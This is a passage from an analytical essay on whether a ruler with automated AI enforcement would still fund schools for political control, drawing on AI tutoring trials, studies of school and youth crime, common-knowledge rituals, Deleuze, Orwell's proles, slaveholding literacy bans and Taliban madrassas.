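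Schooling costs much less in a very poor country. Malawi spends about 48,000 kwacha a year on each primary pupil, according to UNICEF's *Education 2024/25 Budget Brief Malawi*, or roughly $30 to $45 at the exchange rates of the time. Ten years of school would cost $300 to $450 per child, so an ordinary school might be worth keeping even at 99 percent if the illustration's other numbers stayed the same. But a rebel would probably do much less than $1 million of damage in such a poor economy, which would reduce the benefit of schooling.

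### Whether pupils use a tutor on their own

AI tutors can teach well when people work with them. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The study counted gains as equivalent if they differed by up to a quarter of a standard deviation, which is larger than the effect of many school programmes. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), English pupils who revised science with Medly, an AI tutor, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. However, 31 percent of the pupils never took the final test, and the loss was greater in the comparison group.

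Other successful trials relied on adults. Google and the maths platform Eedi reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) that British pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human ones. But human tutors checked all the AI's messages before sending them, and approved 76 percent with almost no changes. In Nigeria, six weeks of sessions with Microsoft's Copilot raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, according to *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Teachers led those sessions (Vota, 2025).

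Many pupils don't use a tutor when they have to work with it on their own. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts, where pupils were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among those assigned to work independently, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first and five in the second.

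Some pupils had a human helper, who encouraged them but did not teach reading. Having a helper raised use of the tutor by about one minute a week in one district and four in the other, but reading scores did not improve. Among pupils working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers. A political tutor might likewise miss the children least attached to school, who could be the ones a ruler most wanted to reach.

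Older students also lose interest. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) followed 11,406 college students who had access to an AI tutor. About 61 percent used it at least once, typically for only five conversations, and the number of users peaked early in the semester.

A ruler could make the tutor compulsory, and Oreopoulos and Low's trial is the best evidence of what that would achieve. Over two school years, they randomly chose year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in compulsory remedial maths sessions. Pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week but mostly ignored the tutor. In the second year, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

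Only 14.5 percent of pupils' messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, replies such as "idk" or requests for jokes. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which is about what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from the exercises without AI. Pupils did not use Khanmigo more after Khan Academy made it open automatically.

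So compulsion and a teacher's presence got pupils to do the exercises but not to talk to the tutor. This is a serious problem for political teaching, because the persuasion experiments suggest that much of a chatbot's advantage comes from conversation. A tutor can't answer a doubt about the official history if the pupil never mentions it. Automated enforcement could help with pupils who never log in, for example by locking their games until they finish the lesson, but making them think about what they read would be much harder.

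However, EdTech Hub reports that Malawian children spent 12 times as long learning on tablets at home as they did in other settings. The home scheme was a pilot with 650 families during Covid-19 school closures, when children had little other teaching. Khanmigo also withheld answers and communicated by text. Oreopoulos and Low think a tutor that spoke, remembered the pupil and took more initiative might get more use. These trials therefore show that a good model is not enough to hold children's attention, but they don't rule out a tutor that could.

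### Daily routine

Even if every child used a tutor, it might not teach the habits that nineteenth-century reformers wanted schools to teach. A tutor could start at eight each morning and insist on polite answers, but a child at home wouldn't have to queue or wait while others took their turn. The trials measured maths, reading and science, so they can't show whether using a tutor makes children more obedient outside lessons.

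Automated enforcement could train some of the same habits as school. If doors stayed shut without the right pass, people would learn to carry it without having practised at school. A ruler whose machines never failed would have little use for other habits. The school routine would be more valuable as insurance against the machines failing, because it teaches children to follow instructions from other people, and a ruler whose machines had stopped working would have to rely on people to give orders.

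### Keeping young people in one place

Schools also keep children occupied and supervised. In *Are Idle Hands the Devil's Workshop?*, Jacob and Lefgren (2003) measured how this affects crime, using daily records from 29 American cities and towns between 1995 and 1999. They compared school days with teacher training days, when pupils stay at home but most other people's routines continue. Weekends and holidays would have been a misleading comparison because adults also behave differently then.

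On school days, young people committed 14 percent less property crime but 28 percent more violent crime. Jacob and Lefgren found little sign that young people were shifting crimes to the days before or after. They attribute the drop in property crime to supervision, which leaves less opportunity to steal, and the rise in violent crime to bringing hundreds of teenagers together, which leads to more fights, including some after school.

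Boshoff, Machin and Sandi, in *Youth Crime and Delinquency In and Out of School*, found something similar in England, using ten years of differences in school closure dates. When school was out, pupils committed more property offences and fewer minor violent ones. Serious violent offences, however, also rose when school was out, whereas in the American study both serious and minor assaults rose on school days. The evidence that school prevents theft is therefore stronger than the evidence on how it affects violence.

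Neither study measured protest, which matters more than crime to a ruler who fears revolt. School keeps teenagers off the streets for part of the day, but it also gives them a place to plan protests. Jacob and Lefgren found no evidence that school helps young people organise crimes together, but planning a protest is quite different, so the finding may not apply to it.

Of the ways a school keeps order, custody is probably the easiest to replace. Any supervised activity could keep teenagers busy, as Jacob and Lefgren point out, so a sports club might do as well as a school. Cameras could deter theft at any hour, and a ruler could use machines to keep children at home by refusing them entry to buses and shops. If nobody needed to work, more parents would also be at home to look after them.

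### Rituals that everyone sees

A morning assembly can strengthen a regime even if nobody believes the speeches. The political scientist Michael Chwe explains why in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015). A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose millions of people would join a march only if a million others did. They will all stay at home unless each of them expects the others to come and to expect the same.

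The same reasoning applies to loyalty. In *Rational Ritual*, quoted in Postrel's *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, Chwe argues that people are more likely to support an authority the more others support it, and that public ceremonies create the necessary common knowledge. A child who sees 300 others salute the flag learns that they all do it, and that they have all seen each other do it.

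An experiment in Mexico suggests that teaching students alone could be a weakness of individual tutors. Chwe describes how Eric Arias tested a radio drama opposing domestic violence in a village in Oaxaca. People who listened alone at home did not significantly change their attitudes to violence against women, but attitudes did change when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings.

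In a laboratory experiment, *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* also found that people were more willing to risk cooperating when they and their partner heard the possible rewards over a loudspeaker than when each heard them privately. The Mexican result comes from one village, and children may respond differently. But if political lessons work the same way, a tutor that persuades each pupil separately could achieve less than a dull speech to the whole school.

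Enforcement would supply only part of this. Public punishments can show everyone that the state is strong, but many automated ones are private, such as a deleted message or a refused train ticket. Television can do more, because viewers of a national ceremony know that others are watching too. A ruler could make every tutor in the country play the anthem at nine o'clock, but children at home couldn't see whether their neighbours were standing, and an official count of participants would be easy to fake.

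Rituals are also risky for a ruler. If half the children at a school assembly refuse to sing, everyone there learns at once that discontent is widespread, and that everyone else has noticed. A ruler who relied on fear might prefer children to learn alone, so that those with doubts never found out how many others shared them. That would be a reason to replace the school with a tutor even if the tutor was less persuasive.

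### Deleuze's prediction

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze predicted the decline of the school in *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), long before today's AI tutors. He started from Michel Foucault's account of modern discipline, in which people pass through a series of enclosed places, including the family, school, barracks and factory, that each shape them for a time. Deleuze thought all these institutions were in crisis and that control was starting to follow people wherever they went.

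He compared the older places to moulds, which give people a fixed shape, and the new control to a mould that keeps changing around them. His example was a city imagined by his collaborator Félix Guattari, where residents open barriers with an electronic card that may stop working on certain days or at certain hours. The computer that tracks each person's position matters more than the barrier. China's health codes worked in much the same way during the pandemic.

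Deleuze expected perpetual training to replace the school and continuous control to replace the examination. An AI tutor that records every answer would make a final exam unnecessary for finding out what a pupil knew. In the interview *Control and Becoming*, Deleuze described constant monitoring of "worker-schoolkids" and said that what governments called school reform was the dismantling of the school.

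The evidence so far goes against Deleuze's forecast. Primary and lower secondary schooling is still compulsory in every country the OECD covers, and most of them increased spending per student between 2015 and 2022. But Deleuze gave no date, so the survival of schools in the 36 years since he wrote doesn't refute him.

His argument also depends on companies needing workers. Deleuze thought businesses would take over education and people would keep retraining because companies made them compete with one another. If the economy no longer needed their labour, companies would have little reason to retrain them. The state might still control people continuously, but if it could track everyone and refuse them entry anywhere, it would not necessarily need to teach them anything. Deleuze therefore helps more in explaining how control could work outside a school than why a ruler would keep paying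 for lessons.

### Smaller schools with compulsory tutors

A ruler could keep schools and combine teachers with software, as Malawi already does. According to International Education News' *Bringing a tablet-based foundational learning program to all the primary schools* (2025), each child in Malawi's programme works independently on a tablet for 150 minutes a week in an ordinary school. The programme reached 500 schools in 2023–24 and aims to cover all 6,000 state primary schools, with 3.8 million pupils.

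Malawi's tablet programme adds to schooling and may strengthen it. In Marketplace's *Malawi looks to tech to solve teacher shortage* (2025), a speaker says that more children come to school because they want to use the tablets. Critics would rather spend the money on teachers, in a country where the average class has 70 children. A government that wanted to save money could instead increase the tutor's hours each year and hire fewer teachers.

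The cheapest arrangement might be a hall where one adult watched a large group of children working with tutors. The adult would not need to know history or believe the official account of it. In one of Robinson and colleagues' districts, the helpers were middle-school pupils. The hall would keep some of the school's routine, most of its custody and a place for ceremonies, although children could also talk to each other there.

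The illustration gives a rough idea of how much school a ruler would fund for control alone. Suppose winning over the full 20,000 people takes both the tutor and some time at school. Half-time school with a tutor would cost $5,100 per child over ten years. It would be worth paying for until the ruler could stop about 75 percent of rebels, compared with just over 50 percent for full-time school.

At 99 percent, the ruler would have only $298 per child left after paying for the tutor, or about $30 a year. A year of school costs $1,000 in the illustration, so $30 would buy five or six days. The ruler would probably use those days for parades and oaths, since the tutor could teach children at home.

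Any more school than that would have to serve some other purpose, such as pleasing parents.

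## Which people rulers would still teach

A ruler doesn't have to teach everyone the same lessons, or teach everyone at all. A ruler who cared only about control might pay to teach the few people who could take control of the machines that keep order, and ignore the rest, who could do little harm even if they hated the regime. The evidence on whether rulers divide people this way comes from a novel used as a thought experiment, the history of three societies that taught people unequally, and a statistical comparison of governments.

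### Orwell's proles

In George Orwell's novel *1984* (1949), the Party that rules Oceania trains its members' minds from childhood but doesn't try to teach its ideology to the "proles", who make up 85 percent of the population. The Inner Party makes up less than 2 percent, and the Outer Party, which carries out its orders, about 13 percent. The police can watch Party members at any moment, but most proles have no surveillance screens in their homes. Proles start work at age twelve. A few police agents move among them, spreading rumours and killing anyone who seems capable of becoming dangerous.

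The reasoning behind this arrangement appears in a forbidden book that the hero reads. To accept it, a ruler would have to believe four things:

1. Most people never revolt on their own, however badly the state treats them, as long as they have nothing to compare their lives with.
2. A few agents can find and remove anyone who might lead them.
3. No military or commercial rival forces the state to educate its workers.
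4. The real danger comes from inside the regime, from ambitious officials or from rulers who begin to doubt themselves.

People probably don't need someone to give them ideas before they revolt. Peasants revolted in Prussia in the 1740s and 1750s, before the state made their children go to school. But a ruler with automated enforcement wouldn't need ordinary people to be passive, because the machines would stop a revolt anyway. Better surveillance would also make possible leaders easier to find, at least those who didn't hide their views.

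According to the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the proles could become dangerous only if industrial progress made it necessary to educate them more highly. AI that replaced workers would instead make educating them less necessary. Orwell's Party also needs the proles to work, and it relies on their simple patriotism to get them to accept longer hours or smaller rations. A ruler who didn't need their labour could do without even that patriotism.

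Technology protects rulers least against threats from inside the regime, because the people who supervise the machines are part of it. Orwell's division between Party members and proles therefore makes more sense for an automated state than for the dictatorships of the 1940s, which needed educated workers and soldiers. But the novel isn't evidence of how real people would behave, because Orwell could make the proles as passive as his story required.

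### What each group is worth to a ruler

The earlier illustration gives very different results for different groups. Suppose again that schooling costs $10,000 per child and persuades 20 percent of would-be rebels not to rebel, and that stopping a rebel costs $10,000. The other numbers, also invented, vary by group.

| Group | Would-be rebels per 100 children | Chance of stopping each | Harm done by each one not stopped | Value of schooling per child |
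|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who will run the machines | 10 | 50% | $1 billion | about $10 million |
| A group the ruler sees as hostile | 50 | 99% | $1 million | $1,990 |
| A majority with no record of revolt | 1 | 99% | $1 million | $40 |

With these numbers, a ruler who wanted just control would pay for full schooling only for the people who will run the machines. A $100 AI tutor would be worth buying for the hostile group, but not for the majority.

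### People who run the machines

Rulers would still have a strong reason to teach the people who know how to switch off the machines, because the machines may not stop them. These people would have the same place in an automated state as the guards whose loyalty Hume thought every ruler needed.

As with future police officers, the ruler can't tell which children will end up in these jobs. The ruler could wait and teach only the adults who take them, which would cost far less than mass schooling. But that may be too late to change what they believe, as it seems to have been with East German conscripts. The ruler could also recruit only from a few trusted schools.

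The Taliban, who have governed Afghanistan since 2021, find some of their loyal staff through madrassas, or Islamic religious schools. According to *Impact on the education sector*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), interviewees said madrassa graduates were easy to recruit into the administration because they often support the Taliban. Some public madrassas have reportedly promised male students good government jobs. Many of these students may have supported the Taliban before they enrolled. A school like this can help a ruler find loyal people even if it doesn't make anyone more loyal.

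### Groups the ruler sees as hostile

Governments have treated hostile groups in opposite ways. China has expanded boarding schools for Uyghur and Tibetan children, while slave states in the American South made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

In 1739 enslaved people in South Carolina rose up in the Stono Rebellion, and the next year the colony banned teaching them to write. Between 1829 and 1834 several Southern states passed laws against teaching enslaved people to read or write, with penalties that included fines, prison and whipping. In those years David Walker, a Black abolitionist, published an open call for rebellion, and Nat Turner led one in Virginia. North Carolina's legislators stated in their law that literacy made enslaved people dissatisfied and led to rebellion, but they still allowed teaching them arithmetic.

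Literacy also threatened enforcement. Enslaved people needed a written pass to travel alone, and any white person could demand to see it. Those who could write could forge passes, and some escaped this way.

These legislators feared revolt just as the rulers of Prussia and Chile did, but came to the opposite conclusion about schools. One reason may be that they could not control what people would read. Like the English elites who worried about radical pamphlets, they expected literate people to find abolitionist writing. Felbiger's argument for willing obedience was also much weaker on a plantation, where an overseer could use force.

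The slaveholding South is probably the nearest historical parallel to a ruler with enough force to do without schools. The parallel is inexact because slaveholders generally allowed religious instruction, and they were refusing to start schooling, not closing existing schools. Some also ignored the laws against teaching enslaved people to read because they wanted enslaved people who could keep accounts or handle business. If machines had done that work, these owners would have had one less reason to allow any education.

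A ruler with automated enforcement would have less to fear from people who can read and write. Knowing how to write doesn't enable anyone to forge a digital pass, and automated censorship could keep most forbidden writing out of reach. The dangerous skill would be breaking into the systems, so a ruler might let a hostile group learn to read but bar it from studying computer science.

### The majority

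Frederick II's advisers proposed separate compulsory curricula for town and country to keep educated peasants from leaving for the cities, according to a passage from Paglayan's book that Kling quotes. A village education would then be worthless for getting a job in the city. Other countries copied the idea.

Rousseau made a similar division. Paglayan points out that his *Emile* describes a rich man's son with a private tutor, while in other works he wanted the state to educate all children to make them obedient. Cheap AI tutors could reverse this arrangement, with poor children learning from a machine while rich families pay for human teachers and classmates.

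If the economy didn't need peasants to stay on the land, a ruler would have no reason to make their education useless in the city. The Prussian peasants also had a record of revolt. Once enforcement is very good, a ruler who educated people only to control them would give almost no schooling to a majority without such a record, and perhaps not even a tutor.

But people who have never revolted may still do so. Many of those who protested against China's pandemic controls in 2022 had probably never protested before. A ruler who ignored the majority would be relying on the machines to control the largest group.

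Children the state ignored would also learn about politics from parents, preachers or foreign websites. Orwell's Party avoids this by cutting its people off from other countries and from the past. A real ruler might do the same with censorship, or regulate schools that other people pay for.

### Possible successors

Even a ruler with perfect machines will die, and somebody else will then control them. According to the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a ruling group lasts as long as it can choose its successors. The Party selects members by examination at sixteen rather than by birth, because it wants to preserve a way of thinking, not a family. Its model is the Catholic Church, which has outlasted hereditary aristocracies.

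A ruler who wants the regime to survive therefore has a reason to teach possible successors to believe in it, but this takes very few schools. Melbourne Asia Review's *The Taliban's madrasas* quotes the claim that one madrassa near Peshawar, Pakistan, educated more Taliban leaders than any other school in the world. Since taking power, the Taliban have opened a few public "jihadi madrassas", which they regard as elite. According to Amu TV's *UN report*, these take up to 1,000 students at a time, and senior officials often give speeches there.

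Mass schooling could help a ruler find abler successors than a few elite schools would, but it would also reveal people who could lead a revolt. Orwell's Party would recruit from the proles if it had no other way to keep the ablest people at the top, but in practice the police kill the most gifted proles. If AI did most of the work of government, a successor's ability would matter less, so rulers would have less reason to search a whole population for talent.

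A ruler who cared only about staying in power might not want capable successors, since the person best prepared to take over is also the most obvious rival.

### What the Taliban teach boys and girls

The Taliban both withhold schooling and expand it. They have barred girls from formal education beyond the sixth grade since September 2021, and women from universities since December 2022. In August 2026, UNICEF (2026) put the number of girls denied secondary education at more than 2.6 million, while UNESCO put it at about 2.4 million, according to Tabla's *UNESCO Says 2.4 million Afghan Girls Denied Access to Secondary Education* (2026). Afghanistan is the only country that effectively closes secondary and higher education to girls and women.

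The number of registered madrassas rose from about 5,000 before the Taliban takeover to almost 23,000 in August 2025. Much of this growth came from registering existing madrassas. EUAA reports that only about 316 are new and that thousands had previously operated without registration. Most are still private, so by registering them the Taliban can gain some control over religious teaching without paying for most of it.

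Estimates of the number of pupils in Afghan madrassas vary widely. The Taliban's chief spokesman has said there are more than two million, according to Amu TV's *Taliban say more than 20,000 religious schools operate across Afghanistan*. The Hamrah Network, an Afghan organisation in exile, puts the number at more than 3.65 million children, according to O'Donnell's *Kabul's classrooms rebuilt in the Taliban's own image*. Even the higher figure is below the number of pupils in public primary schools, which was about 6.6 million in 2025, according to Global Issues' *Afghan children face narrowing path to education, UN agencies report* (2026).

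For many Afghan girls, a madrassa is the only choice after primary school. Zan Times' *Send your daughters or you get no aid* (2025) describes an investigation in eight of Afghanistan's 34 provinces, which concluded that the Taliban had deliberately left girls no alternative. The Taliban have also removed recent additions to the ordinary school curriculum, such as lessons on democracy, and told universities to stop teaching 18 subjects.

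The control motive explains the changes to lessons better than it explains the ban on girls. Girls leaving primary school were not the people most likely to overthrow the Taliban, who justify the ban by their interpretation of Islamic law. They first called it temporary, and some leaders said they wanted ordinary schools to reopen once they had resolved security issues, according to ABC 17 News. UNICEF estimates that restrictions on girls' education and women's employment cost Afghanistan $84 million a year in lost output. The Taliban have kept the restrictions anyway, which suggests that doctrine matters more to them here than revenue.

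Schools may also help the Taliban watch families. The Hamrah Network reports that some parents withdrew their sons from madrassas after learning that the schools had encouraged the boys to report on relatives. Machines that listened in people's homes would make child informers much less useful.

Rahimi and Watkins (2025), in *The Taliban's Dynamic Efforts to Integrate and Regulate Madrasas*, warn that limits on reporting and the bitter politics of the subject have led to rumours and mistakes. They found no evidence of military training in the jihadi madrassas, though they could not rule out that some prepare students for jobs in the security forces. The Taliban still rely on people to enforce their rules, so we can't tell from Afghanistan what they would teach if machines did it.

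### Three kinds of ruler

In *Public Schooling, Indoctrination, and Totalitarianism* (1999), the economist John Lott compared countries over time and found that more totalitarian governments invested more in both schools and state-owned media. Education spending also varied in similar ways to state ownership of television stations. Lott concluded that governments use both schools and media to control what people know, and he found further support for this in what happened when communism fell.

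The comparison with television is useful because a state-owned station does little to make people better workers. *Who Owns the Media*, a separate study, found that the evidence better fits the theory that state ownership of media undermines political and economic freedom than the theory that it serves the public. But state schooling and state television may have grown together simply because communist states owned nearly everything. Those states also had other reasons to build schools, since they wanted engineers and promised equality. Spending figures don't show what teachers taught, and all the governments Lott studied still needed workers and human police. His results are therefore weak evidence about what a repressive ruler who needed neither would do.

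A secure dictator without an ideology would have the least reason to teach most people. A dictator who taught only to keep control would train the people who run the machines, perhaps provide cheap tutoring for hostile groups, and teach everyone else little. Equatorial Guinea, where the state barely developed apart from the security services, may be the closest current example. Such a dictator might still keep schools open to avoid angering parents or to look respectable abroad.

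An ideological party that cared only about control would teach selectively in the same way, but its doctrine could lead it to teach more people or fewer. A party that wants to remake all of society has a reason to teach everyone, even people who could never threaten it. But Orwell's Party is fanatical about its own members' beliefs and indifferent to the proles', and the Taliban's doctrine leads them to deny girls schooling that most governments provide. Whom a party would teach therefore depends less on how strongly its leaders believe their doctrine than on whom they think it is for.

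An elected government has less reason to fund schools for control, because it needs people's votes as well as their obedience. It might want schools to teach support for its own party, but its opponents could win the next election and take over the curriculum. If most parents wanted schools, their votes would probably keep schools open even when nobody needed to work and machines kept order.

Lott also found that governments that redistribute more wealth invest more in schooling and state media. If that pattern continued, a government that supported nearly everyone from the earnings of machines might spend more on schools than governments do now. But redistribution today takes money from working people, who may need to be persuaded to accept it, and that reason for schooling would not apply if the money came from machines.

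Voting protects schooling only for families who can vote. Elected legislatures passed the Southern laws against teaching enslaved people, who could not vote. An elected government with automated enforcement could fund good schools for voters' children and neglect the children of migrants or other people without a vote. If it used that enforcement to stay in office after losing an election, parents who can vote would also lose their power over the school budget.
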